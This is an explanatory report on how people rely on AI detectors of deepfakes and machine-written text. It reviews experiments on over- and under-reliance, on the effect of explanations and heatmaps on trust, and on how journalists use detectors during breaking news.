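A reader who understands a verdict still has to decide whether to believe it over their own judgement. Someone who has studied a photograph and thinks it is real may then see a detector score it 90% likely to be fake. They can change their mind or keep their view, and either choice can be a mistake.

### Counting the switches

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. A teacher who distrusts a detector, for example, may still follow its verdict to save time.

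The simplest measure of reliance is how often a reader's answer matches the tool's. This overstates reliance, because people would have given many of the same answers without any tool. Most experimenters therefore ask for a judgement, show the verdict and ask again. They count how often people change their first answer to match the tool's, either as a share of all cases or as a share of the cases where person and tool disagreed. When people answer on a scale, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice:

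weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (tool's answer − first answer)

If a reader first puts the chance of a fake at 30%, sees a score of 90% and moves to 45%, they have moved 15 of the 60 percentage points toward the score, which is a weight of 0.25.

Neither number shows whether the reader was right to change their answer. Suppose three picture editors check the same 100 photographs with a detector that classifies 80 of them correctly. Without the detector, each editor classifies 70 correctly. Each editor disagrees with the detector on 30 photographs, and the detector is correct on 20 of those.

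| | Editor A | Editor B | Editor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Right verdicts rejected (under-reliance) | 6 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Wrong verdicts adopted (over-reliance) | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Right answers at the end | 83 | 69 | 80 |

Editors A and B switch equally often and end up agreeing with the detector equally often, but A gains 13 right answers by switching, while B loses one. Editor C switches whenever the detector disagrees and over-relies on it the most, but does much better than B because this detector is usually right when it disagrees with an editor.

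People sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the tool. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged the same videos twice without a detector and reversed 28% of their answers on one set of videos and 33% on another. They had received corrective feedback, which must have caused some of the reversals, but people also change their answers without new information. To isolate the effect of a verdict, an experiment needs a comparison group that judges the same items twice without seeing one.

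Asking participants for a first judgement may also make them less willing to change their answer after seeing the tool's verdict. A teacher who pastes an essay into a detector often sees the score before reading the essay closely, and so has no earlier opinion to defend. If first judgements do have this effect, these experiments understate over-reliance in ordinary use.

### Alarms and silence

A moderator can follow a tool by removing every post it flags, by never opening the posts it doesn't flag, or both. A single figure for reliance mixes up these two behaviours. The second is also harder to observe, because a moderator who never opens a post makes no judgement about it that researchers can count. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by attaching a verdict to every item, as Zhou and colleagues did when they found that people followed "real" verdicts more often than "synthetic" ones.

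People are poor at catching the fakes a detector misses. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, had people judge videos without any tool. When half the videos were fake, participants caught 73% of the fakes, but when only a fifth were, they caught 55%. Their ability to tell real from fake had not measurably declined, but they needed more obvious signs before calling a video fake. A detector that catches most fakes leaves few among the unflagged items, so a person who checks those items will probably miss a larger share of the fakes for the same reason.

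### A detector that was always right

Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, tested how people respond to a commercial image detector. They told 292 UK adults that they were helping to develop a detection tool. Each participant saw ten pictures, five of them AI-generated. The pictures had circulated online as disinformation or resembled ones that had. Each participant saw either only realistic-looking pictures or only unrealistic ones, and either only more emotional pictures or only less emotional ones, as rated by 75 people beforehand.

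Participants saw each picture for ten seconds, then said whether it was AI-generated and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Next they saw Hive's actual verdict, a percentage likelihood that the picture was AI-generated, along with a reminder that such tools are not 100% accurate. They could then change their answer.

Across 2,920 judgements, participants changed their answer in 41% of cases when the pictures were realistic and 34% when they were not. Each extra point of self-rated confidence lowered the odds of a change by about 18%, so the odds at the top of the scale were less than a third of those at the bottom. Younger participants and those with a more positive view of AI changed their answers more often. The emotional content of the pictures made no clear difference.

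Hive's verdicts were right for every picture, because Farooq and de Vreese had chosen the tool for its accuracy on this set. The experiment therefore can't reveal over-reliance, because it can't distinguish participants who would follow any score from those who can judge well when to follow one.

The percentages also include people who already agreed with Hive and had no reason to switch. Participants correctly identified 67% of the unrealistic AI pictures but only 54% of the realistic ones, so those who saw realistic pictures had more mistakes to correct. That alone could explain most or all of the seven-point gap, even if realism made people no more willing to defer to Hive.

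When participants disagreed with Hive, they seem to have switched to its answer most of the time. If they had guessed on the real photographs and got half of them wrong, then counting their errors on the AI pictures too, they would have disagreed with Hive on about 42% of the unrealistic pictures and 48% of the realistic ones. To reach the reported totals, they would have had to switch in more than four out of five disagreements, assuming that nobody abandoned a right answer. If they did better than guessing, the share would be higher. Switching was easy because participants could no longer see the picture and were asked directly whether they wanted to change their answer.

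### Wrong scores on deepfake videos

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports an older experiment that did include wrong verdicts. It used the detector that had won a public contest with more than 2,000 entries. The detector and the fakes are out of date, so the detector's accuracy is only of historical interest, but how people reacted to its mistakes still matters.

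The researchers recruited 304 people online. Participants rated each video on a slider from certainly real to certainly fake, then saw the detector's estimate and could adjust their rating. They typically spent 22 seconds on the first answer and 3 on the second. They moved the slider in 24% of cases and switched between real and fake in 12%. Their accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. The detector alone was right on 80% of the same videos, so the average participant would have done better by copying it.

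Seeing the detector's estimate made participants 10.4% more accurate on average on the 40 videos it judged correctly, and 2.7% less accurate on the other ten, where it was wrong or undecided. The effect was much larger on some of those ten. For example, the detector gave one very blurry deepfake a 28% chance of being fake, and accuracy on it fell by 18%.

The detector's scores reduced accuracy most on two deepfakes of political leaders, which Groh and colleagues analysed separately. The detector gave a fake Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being fake, and the share of participants who identified it correctly fell from 56% to 34% once they saw that score. It gave a fake Vladimir Putin 8%, and the share fell from 70% to 55%. Most participants had beaten the detector on the leaders' videos before they saw its scores, and they could draw on what they knew of the two men, which the detector could not.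 Many still gave up a correct answer because they took a low score as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### When the person is the better detector

How much a reader should defer to a detector depends on which of them is more accurate on the material in question. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors they had trained on public collections of deepfakes. Half the people judged videos from a standard test set drawn from YouTube. The other half judged videos that volunteers had filmed at home on their own phones and similar devices, showing everyday activities such as drinking coffee or opening a closet, along with face-swapped versions of those videos.

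| Average accuracy | People | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 0.743 | 0.610 |
| Everyday phone videos | 0.784 | 0.537 |

On the phone videos, the average detector did barely better than chance. The average includes weak detectors, and the team did not test the commercial services that a newsroom would buy. But newsrooms and courts often receive phone footage.

People and detectors also made different mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues pooled the answers within each group and looked for videos on which the pooled answer was confidently wrong. No video produced a confident error in both groups. People mostly mistook deepfakes for real videos, while the detectors mistook real videos for deepfakes, although there were only eight such detector errors. Averaging the two groups' answers raised accuracy on the standard set to 94%, from 89% for the pooled people and 87% for the pooled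 detectors. On the phone videos, averaging did not improve on the 93% that people reached without the detectors, but it removed the few confident errors.

The experiment didn't measure reliance, because no participant saw a detector's verdict. Its results do show why a disagreement between a person and a detector is hard to settle. The typical human error is to call a fake video real, and the typical detector error was to call a real video fake. In either case, the video looks real to the reader and the tool has flagged it, so knowing these tendencies doesn't tell the reader whether they or the tool made the mistake.

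Whether people or programs are better at spotting deepfakes can depend on the medium. The University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026) describes a study in which programs identified fake still faces with up to 97% accuracy, while people did no better than chance. On videos, the programs performed at chance and people were right about two-thirds of the time. An editor who learned to trust a detector on portraits would be wrong to trust it equally on video.

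### How sure the reader feels

In the Hive experiment, people who were confident in their answers kept them. Confidence only partly indicates accuracy, so it was not always a good reason to do so.

In a second experiment, Josephs and colleagues gave 298 people always-correct verdicts on deepfake videos. People who were generally more confident changed their answers less often, regardless of their accuracy. Once the researchers controlled for confidence, accuracy made no difference to how often people accepted the tool's help.

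Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, had 195 young adults judge real and fake videos of public figures. Participants correctly identified 79% of the real videos and 72% of the fakes, but their average confidence was the same for both, at about 3.6 out of 5.

People's confidence about a particular video is a better guide to whether they are right than their general belief in their own ability. Postiglione and colleagues put people's confidence on a scale from 0.5 to 1, and on the standard test set it averaged 0.87 when they were right and 0.74 when they were wrong. The detectors' confidence differed much less, averaging 0.85 when they were right and 0.81 when they were wrong. How good participants thought they were beforehand was unrelated to how well they did. A reader who feels unsure about a clip therefore has some reason to give the tool more weight, but general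 confidence in their own ability is no reason to overrule it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system without adequate checking. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, say the risk is greatest when people are short of time and know that the system generally outperforms them. A moderator with a long queue and a good classifier is in that position.

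Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's accurate advice. Ibrahim and colleagues say its causes include past errors, discomfort with automation, and people's overestimation of their own ability. The same person can show both tendencies. A teacher might follow a detector for a year, wrongly accuse a student because of it, and then ignore it even when it is right.

People can only react to errors they find out about. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared two experiments in which participants discussed questions with AI assistants of differing reliability. When participants got feedback after each conversation, their reliance came to follow the assistant's record. In an otherwise identical experiment without feedback, reliance did not change with experience. The study tested chat assistants, but people who use detectors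 often get no feedback either. If a student denies having used a chatbot, for example, the teacher may never learn who was right.

The errors people hear about may be unrepresentative. An innocent student will protest a false alarm, but nobody complains when a machine-written essay passes. If readers learn about errors mainly from complaints, they will come to distrust flags and keep trusting clean results, even when the tool misses far more machine-written essays than it wrongly flags human ones. No experiment in this report has tested this directly.

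### When two judges do worse than one

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether people working with AI perform better than either alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

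The researchers expressed every result as Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. Human-AI combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. People can therefore do better with a tool than without it and still do worse than the tool alone, as Groh's participants did.

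The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54 compared with leaving the AI to decide. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same set-up and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | Together |
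|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused two species, but people who can hardly tell fake hotel reviews from real ones have no basis for judging the AI's answer. Much detector use is like the hotel review task, since people often use a detector because they can't tell for themselves.

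This alone does not justify removing the person. The experiments scored performance on set tasks, and a school that let a detector decide misconduct cases would lose things they did not score, such as a hearing for the student. The comparison also assumes that someone has measured whether the person or the tool is better, and the deepfake studies suggest that this depends on the material.

### The evidence of distrust

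Public records of AI failures make the common claim that users simply trust machines too much look plausible, but they rarely include people who ignored a correct warning, because in those cases the AI did nothing wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues used language models to search 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for cases of over-reliance. They found that such cases had made up a sustained share of the reports over the past decade.

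Experiments that count both errors suggest that people are more likely to reject a correct AI answer than to adopt a wrong one. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. One was Groh's, and others covered news headlines, fake hotel reviews and medical images. Person and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. People then adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

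In every 100 cases, people and the AI disagreed about 34 times, and the AI was right in about 21 of those disagreements and wrong in about 13. At those rates, people rejected good advice about 14 times and accepted bad advice fewer than 3 times, so their final answer was right in 17 or 18 of the 34. They would have been right in 21 if they had always switched to the AI's answer, and in 13 if they had never switched. Under-reliance therefore caused about five times as many errors as over-reliance in these experiments.

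The disputed cases were not so unclear that anyone would have hesitated. Berger and colleagues checked how a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, judged them. When the AI was right, that person gave the same answer 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had received the AI's advice but would have had to give up their own answer to follow it.

Readers' reluctance is only half the trouble. Berger and colleagues borrow two measures from signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out signals from noise. One, d′, measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. The other, c, measures their general reluctance to take advice. With z as the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve, the pooled rates give:

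d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) ≈ 0.43

c = −½ × [z(0.34) + z(0.20)] ≈ 0.63

A d′ of zero would mean people could not tell good advice from bad. At 0.43, someone shown one right and one wrong piece of advice would pick the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The positive c means people leaned towards rejecting advice, whether it was right or wrong.

A verdict alone does little to raise d′, because the reader is still looking at the same picture. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports that warning labels did not enable people to find the flaws themselves by looking closer. A warning may therefore work only on people who trust its source, and others may dismiss it as politically biased.

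In the Hive experiment, by contrast, participants apparently deferred to the verdict in most disagreements. But they had seen each picture for only ten seconds, and the verdicts were always right, so deferring did them no harm. Groh's participants were slow to follow a detector that was usually right, yet many abandoned the correct answer about Kim Jong-un after seeing a confident wrong score. People who can't tell good verdicts from bad ones will reject some right verdicts and accept some wrong ones, whereas a general tendency to trust machines too much would explain only the second mistake.

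This limits what general advice can achieve. Telling readers to be more sceptical or more trusting changes c but not d′, so it reduces one kind of error and increases the other. More trust would have improved accuracy with the tools in Berger's datasets, which were right in most disagreements, but reduced it on the phone videos, where the average detector was close to guessing.

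## What explanations and heatmaps do to trust

People who can't tell right verdicts from wrong ones need more information than the verdict. Many tools therefore add a rationale, such as a heatmap over a photograph, highlighted sentences in an essay or a paragraph of explanation. Designers hope that readers will notice when the rationale is bad, which would raise d′. But a rationale could also make the verdict more persuasive, so that readers follow it more often whether it is right or wrong.

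### Where rationales come from

A rationale is faithful if it describes what determined the score. A faithful rationale can accompany a wrong verdict, and it then shows the bad reason behind that verdict. An unfaithful rationale can be convincing without giving readers any information about the tool.

A heatmap colours the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier's score. One common method, LIME, hides different parts of the picture, runs the classifier again on each altered copy and uses the changes in the score to estimate how much each part contributed. Another, Grad-CAM, uses the network's internal signals to calculate how strongly the score depends on each area. Both methods measure the classifier's actual behaviour, so the result is roughly faithful but contains very little information. A bright patch over a mouth shows that the mouth affected the score, but not whether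 the classifier reacted to misshapen teeth, compression or something no person would recognise. Because the colours usually show relative influence, even an authentic photograph will have a brightest patch.

Some tools draw an overlay that looks like a heatmap but means something else. LayLens (Narang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a website that explains deepfakes to laypeople, puts a pulsating mask over the region it flags as possibly altered. The mask is a second prediction, about which part is fake, and it can be wrong even if the picture is a fake.

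LIME can also highlight text, using words instead of patches. Highlighting that looks the same can also mark sentences that a detector scored one at a time, or passages that a person or a language model picked out as telling.

A ranked list of features shows which measurable properties counted for and against a verdict. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *NOTAI.AI*, describe a text detector that calculates 22 features, among them average word length, the share of commas and the score of another detector, and combines them with a large set of decision trees. A method called TreeSHAP then divides the result into one contribution per feature, positive if it pushed towards "AI" and negative if it pushed towards "human". On the detector's internal scale the contributions φ add up to the result ℓ:

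ℓ = starting value + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₂₂

probability of AI = 1 / (1 + e^−ℓ)

If the log-odds ℓ is 2, the detector shows 88%. If word length contributed 1.5 to ℓ, a user can subtract that contribution on screen, which lowers ℓ to 0.5 and the displayed score to 62%. The program doesn't analyse the text again, so the detector might give a different score to a similar text with ordinary word lengths. The interface warns users about this.

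The contributions matched the detector's own results to within a few millionths on average, so the list is very faithful to the last step of the calculation. Readers still can't do much with it. The most influential feature is a measure of how predictable the sentences are to a language model, and the next is the other detector's score, which comes with no reasons. Even a simple feature like average sentence length is hard to interpret. An average of about 20 to 27 words usually counts as a sign of a human, and 29 to 36 as a sign of AI. A teacher could verify the average and still not know whether it is a good reason for suspicion.

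Retrieved evidence is documents found by a search, such as encyclopedia passages about a disputed claim. These documents may not have influenced the tool's verdict, but that matters less than it does for a heatmap, because readers can use the documents to judge the claim themselves.

Explanations written by language models differ in how closely they are connected to the score. NOTAI.AI passes its ranked features to a language model, which puts them into plain words after the detector has reached its verdict. In LayLens, one model writes a technical account of the suspected manipulation, and the reader gets a second model's simplified version. TELL, a text detector that Creo and Ranganath (2026) introduce in *Show, Don't TELL*, writes comments on individual passages in the same output as its verdict. All three produce fluent prose that doesn't show readers how it was generated.

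### Persuasive when right and when wrong

An explanation with no useful content will still raise people's accuracy if it makes them defer to an AI that is far better than they are at the task. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that earlier experiments used such an AI, for example to spot fake hotel reviews. People who saw explanations in those experiments made more accurate decisions, but this may have been only because they deferred to the AI more.

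Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, and others answered 20 logic questions like those on American law school admission tests. One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a sentence or two of argument for the logic questions.

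On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights from LIME reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, people were more accurate with an explanation of the AI's answer when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

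The exception was the book reviews, where the highlights improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that nearly anyone could judge, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and came to rely on it less.

Surprisingly, accuracy did not change significantly in groups where a researcher, instead of LIME, picked out the most convincing phrases by hand. Those phrases had no connection with how the AI reached its answer. People who judge a review from highlighted phrases may be using them only to find the important part of the review faster, rather than to learn about the AI.

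*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own internal confidence. People who read the model's default explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's. It also narrowed the gap in how well each distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This worked better than the hedged wording in an earlier experiment, which made people doubt good and bad answers alike. The reason may be that the doubt expressed in the reworded explanations varied with the model's confidence, which gave people some information about which answers to doubt.

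### An explanation or the evidence itself

If explanations persuade too well, a tool could instead show readers the underlying evidence and let them draw their own conclusions. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared giving people explanations with giving them evidence. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. Half the claims were false, and all were written to be hard to check.

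One group saw only the claims. Another saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved for each claim. A third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages, and a fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and its single explanations gave the right answer for 78% of the claims.

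Overall, people were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.0 with the explanation. But people who read the explanation did very badly on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
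| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Many wrote that it had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

If the rates in the table held for other tools, people who read an explanation would be more accurate overall than people who read the passages whenever the explanation was right in more than about 70% of cases. Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, so people should now usually be more accurate with the explanation, and take less than half the time. But they would still accept about two-thirds of the explanation's mistakes. A fact-checker who considers one published error worse than many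 slow checks should therefore keep reading the passages.

People who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For instance, ChatGPT labeled as false a claim about where the judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave facts that confirmed the claim. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, so readers would more often lack their most useful clue.

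Showing explanations for both sides removed much of the over-reliance, but people also rejected more right answers. Accuracy rose by 21 points where the single explanation was wrong and fell by 14 where it was right, so at these rates showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the tool is wrong more than 40% of the time. If every answer that matched ChatGPT's counts as acceptance, d′, which measures how well people told its right answers from its wrong ones, is about 0.74 with one explanation and 0.76 with two. Seeing both sides made people more reluctant to agree but hardly any better at spotting mistakes. ChatGPT could argue well for a falsehood. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated the wrong ranking as if Wikipedia had confirmed it, so readers who didn't know the right one had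 to choose between two confident explanations.

For people who saw only the passages, the same calculation gives a d′ of 0.91. But the groups were small, and each person saw only four or five wrong explanations. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, later found a similar result in cases where an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Seeing only its evidence helped people when the fact-checker was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong.

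Showing people both the explanation and the passages did not combine the advantages of each. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they seem to have read the passages. But they were right on only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages.

A written explanation can itself contain outside evidence, so explanations and evidence are not always separate. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, showed eight news items to 406 paid online workers and 27 journalists. A simulated AI rated each item's truthfulness, and the researchers made it wrong about two of the eight. One group saw only the rating. Another also saw highlighted claims and emotional language, and a readability grade. The third saw the rating and a short free-text explanation that people had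 written using sources such as the fact-checking site Snopes.

The online workers were right 73% of the time before they saw the AI's rating and 82% afterwards. The journalists went from 88% to 89%, which could be chance. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that free-text explanations brought laypeople close to the level of experts. They base this on journalists being significantly more accurate than online workers in the group with highlights but not in the group with free text. This evidence is weak because only ten journalists saw the free text, so the study could easily have missed a real gap. The gap wasn't significant in the group without explanations either.

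On the two items the AI got wrong, online workers over-relied on it more than journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues partly blame the free-text explanations, but their main comparison groups answers by type of news item, not type of explanation, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. They also chose clearly true or clearly false items for the AI to get wrong, so that its mistakes would be easier to notice. People would probably follow the AI's wrong answers more often on harder items.

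### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain, rather than being unable to resist an explanation. In most earlier experiments, checking saved no effort over doing the task. For example, checking an AI's written reasons for its answer to a reading-comprehension question takes about as much reading and thinking as answering the question. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

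One study gave 731 people mazes with four possible exits each. A simulated AI picked an exit for each maze and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a lot of work to solve, it reduced over-reliance. Written directions such as "left, left, up" contained the same information but didn't reduce over-reliance, presumably because tracing them through the maze took so much work. In another version, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. Over-reliance also fell when people earned 50 cents for a right answer instead of one cent.

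The argument comes down to an inequality. Checking a verdict is worth the effort if

p × r × B > C

where p is the chance that the verdict is wrong, r is the chance that looking at the rationale would expose the mistake, B is the value of catching it and C is the effort of looking. The bonus changed B, and the written directions changed C. Because a wrong route always crossed a wall, r was as high as it could be for anyone who followed the route carefully.

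Most detectors offer a much lower r. Suppose a tool flags a portrait as a face swap. A heatmap over the face takes a second to look at, but it does almost nothing to expose a mistake, since a wrongly flagged portrait could have the same heatmap. A link to the original photograph, with a different face on the same body, also takes seconds to check and nearly settles the question. The Wikipedia passages in the experiment by Si and colleagues were useful but slow to read. So a rationale should help most when the reader couldn't easily have judged the item alone, when the check is quick, and when a wrong verdict leaves a fault the reader can see.

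The inequality also implies that better tools will get less scrutiny, because p shrinks. If one flag in a thousand is wrong, readers have little reason to study the detector's rationale unless a mistake would do serious harm. Skipping the rationale is sensible for each reader on each flag. B is enormous for a student who is wrongly accused, but the student doesn't decide whether to check.

### Text detectors that give reasons

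A text detector can rarely show anything as decisive as an original photograph. Creo and Ranganath argue that it should at least point to specific evidence, because a professor who knows only that an essay scored "95% AI" can't defend an accusation at a hearing. TELL marks passages, labels each as a sign of AI or human writing, and gives a reason.

One of its examples is a text that describes a file-sharing system with two servers, then calls one of them the client. TELL points out the contradiction, and a reader can confirm it in seconds. It is harder to confirm that the contradiction is a sign of AI, because people contradict themselves too. The reader would have to know how much more often such contradictions occur in AI text than in human text. With the maze solver, by contrast, a route through a wall is enough to prove a mistake.

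Creo and Ranganath criticise explanations that a tool writes after it has a score, because they can easily misreport how the tool reached it. However, writing the reasons together with the verdict doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. During part of TELL's training, the researchers gave it the correct label so that it would learn which comments fit, which gave it some practice in finding reasons for an answer it already had. They also rewarded it for comments that another language model rated as credible. Such a rating measures something close to persuasiveness, and is little evidence of whether a comment influenced the verdict.

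TELL performs reasonably well as a detector. Given a random AI text and a random human text, it ranks the AI text as more suspicious about 93% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it catches 64% of AI texts, compared with 58% for an open detector from Pangram on the same test.

Creo and Ranganath compared TELL's comments with comments by human experts on 200 documents. Five language models acted as judges and preferred TELL's comments 72% of the time, for qualities such as concreteness and plausibility. There were no human judges because the budget didn't allow it. TELL's comments were also about a quarter longer than the experts', and if its readers are like those in the study of longer explanations, the extra length alone could make them more confident. Creo and Ranganath acknowledge that explanations can anchor people to a wrong verdict. In many of TELL's failures,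 they found no sign of AI or human authorship that a person could point to, so no honest rationale for those texts could give a reader much to check.

NOTAI.AI examines a narrower question, whether its plain-language explanations match the ranked features behind them. Two language models checked 500 explanations. One judged 98.6% faithful, while the other returned only 454 usable judgements and rated 94.5% of those faithful. The two models rarely agreed on which explanations were unfaithful. The published agreement figures imply that at least one model faulted about 30 explanations, and that both faulted only two of these.

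An explanation that passes this test accurately summarises the detector's calculation, even when the detector is wrong. NOTAI.AI wrongly flagged 5.3% of the human texts in its main evaluation, and it can explain a false alarm as faithfully as a correct flag. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the interface improves anyone's judgement.

### What readers like

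People often like explanations that don't improve their accuracy. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, 57% of people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence on beer reviews found its help useful. That figure was 70% among people who also saw phrases picked by a researcher and adapted to how confident the AI was. The figures were 49% and 65% for book reviews, and 45% and 63% for logic questions. A company that relied on these ratings would add the explanations, although they did not significantly improve accuracy.

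Schmitt and colleagues found that online workers trusted the simulated AI more when it came with highlights or free text, and found it more useful and easier to understand. The AI was wrong about the same two items in every version, so the versions they trusted more were no more reliable.

People can find a warning more useful without trusting it more. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) studied warnings from an imaginary system that combined AI with ordinary people's ratings. The warnings made people more discerning about which news they would share, with or without an explanation. Explanations seemed to strengthen this effect a little, but the evidence was only suggestive. People found the explained warnings somewhat more informative but didn't report trusting them more.

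LayLens has so far been tested only on people's preferences and ratings. Narang and colleagues asked 15 people to compare the technical and simplified explanations of ten pictures each. People preferred the simplified version in 65% of cases and said it took less mental effort in 81%. They also rated it significantly clearer and easier to understand, but not significantly more accurate.

These are good reasons to write plainly, since nobody can check an explanation they don't understand. But all ten pictures were fakes, so the study couldn't show whether a simple explanation would also make people doubt a real photograph, or whether people could tell real photographs from fakes.

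LayLens also shows the suspicious picture beside a reconstruction of what the original might have looked like, and participants found this helpful in 69% of cases. The reconstruction resembles the most useful kind of rationale, a link to the true original, but an image generator makes it by following the tool's own instructions for undoing the suspected change. If the tool wrongly flagged an authentic photograph, the reader could see an invented "original" next to the real one, with no independent evidence of which to believe.

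After the session, 80% of the participants felt more confident that they could detect deepfakes in future, but nobody tested whether they could. Josephs and colleagues found that confident people are less likely to accept a correct verdict, so this added confidence may do harm if it is misplaced.

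## How journalists use detectors when a story is breaking

In most of the experiments described so far, people had only the item and the tool's output. A journalist can also call whoever sent the video, look for other footage of the same scene, or delay the story. According to the review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), newsrooms combine a detector's score with other evidence, such as who first posted the file, what its metadata records, whether the sound matches the lip movements, and whether independent sources agree. These checks take time, and during a breaking story a competitor may publish before a newsroom finishes them.

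### Role-played breaking news

In *Dungeons & Deepfakes*, Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how 24 US journalists work when a story is breaking. They borrowed their method from Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players say what they want to do and then learn what happens. The researchers wrote breaking-news scenarios involving videos that might be fake, and the journalists chose how to verify the videos and whether to publish. The journalists could use DeFake, a detector the researchers built for journalists, which analyses single frames, changes between frames, the sound and the speaker's identity.

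Earlier experiments showed every participant a verdict, but the journalists in this study decided whether and when to ask for one. They started with traditional methods such as contacting established sources, according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*. Some turned to the DeFake detector after running into an obstacle, such as a shortage of time. They checked videos more thoroughly when the story could have a large social or political impact.

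A few journalists relied too much on DeFake, especially when its result matched their first impression. Such a match is evidence, but it's easy to overrate. Suppose a reporter thinks a video is 70% likely to be real, and a detector doesn't flag it. If the detector catches three-quarters of fakes and wrongly flags 13% of real videos, the reporter should now be about 89% sure the video is real, which still leaves about a one-in-nine chance that it's fake. This calculation assumes that the reporter and the detector make unrelated mistakes. If the clip is so blurred that neither could detect a flaw, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

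Reporters are more likely to publish this mistake if they use the detector late. A reporter who runs it because nobody is answering the phone has little to compare the verdict with and little time to follow up if it is surprising. If a witness has already said something that contradicts the verdict, the reporter at least has a reason to keep checking.

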